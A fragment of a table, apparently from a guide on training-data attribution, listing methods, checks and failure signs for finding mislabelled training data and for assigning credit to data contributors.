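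| Finding bad data | unnormalised self-influence, or a contrast with corrected outputs | inspect a sample by hand, then remove the confirmed errors and measure the error rate after retraining | rare but correct examples near the top |
| Assigning credit | summed scores for everything one contributor supplied, averaged over several training runs | retrain without the whole contribution, with several seeds | shares that change with the seed, or fall because someone else supplied near-copies |
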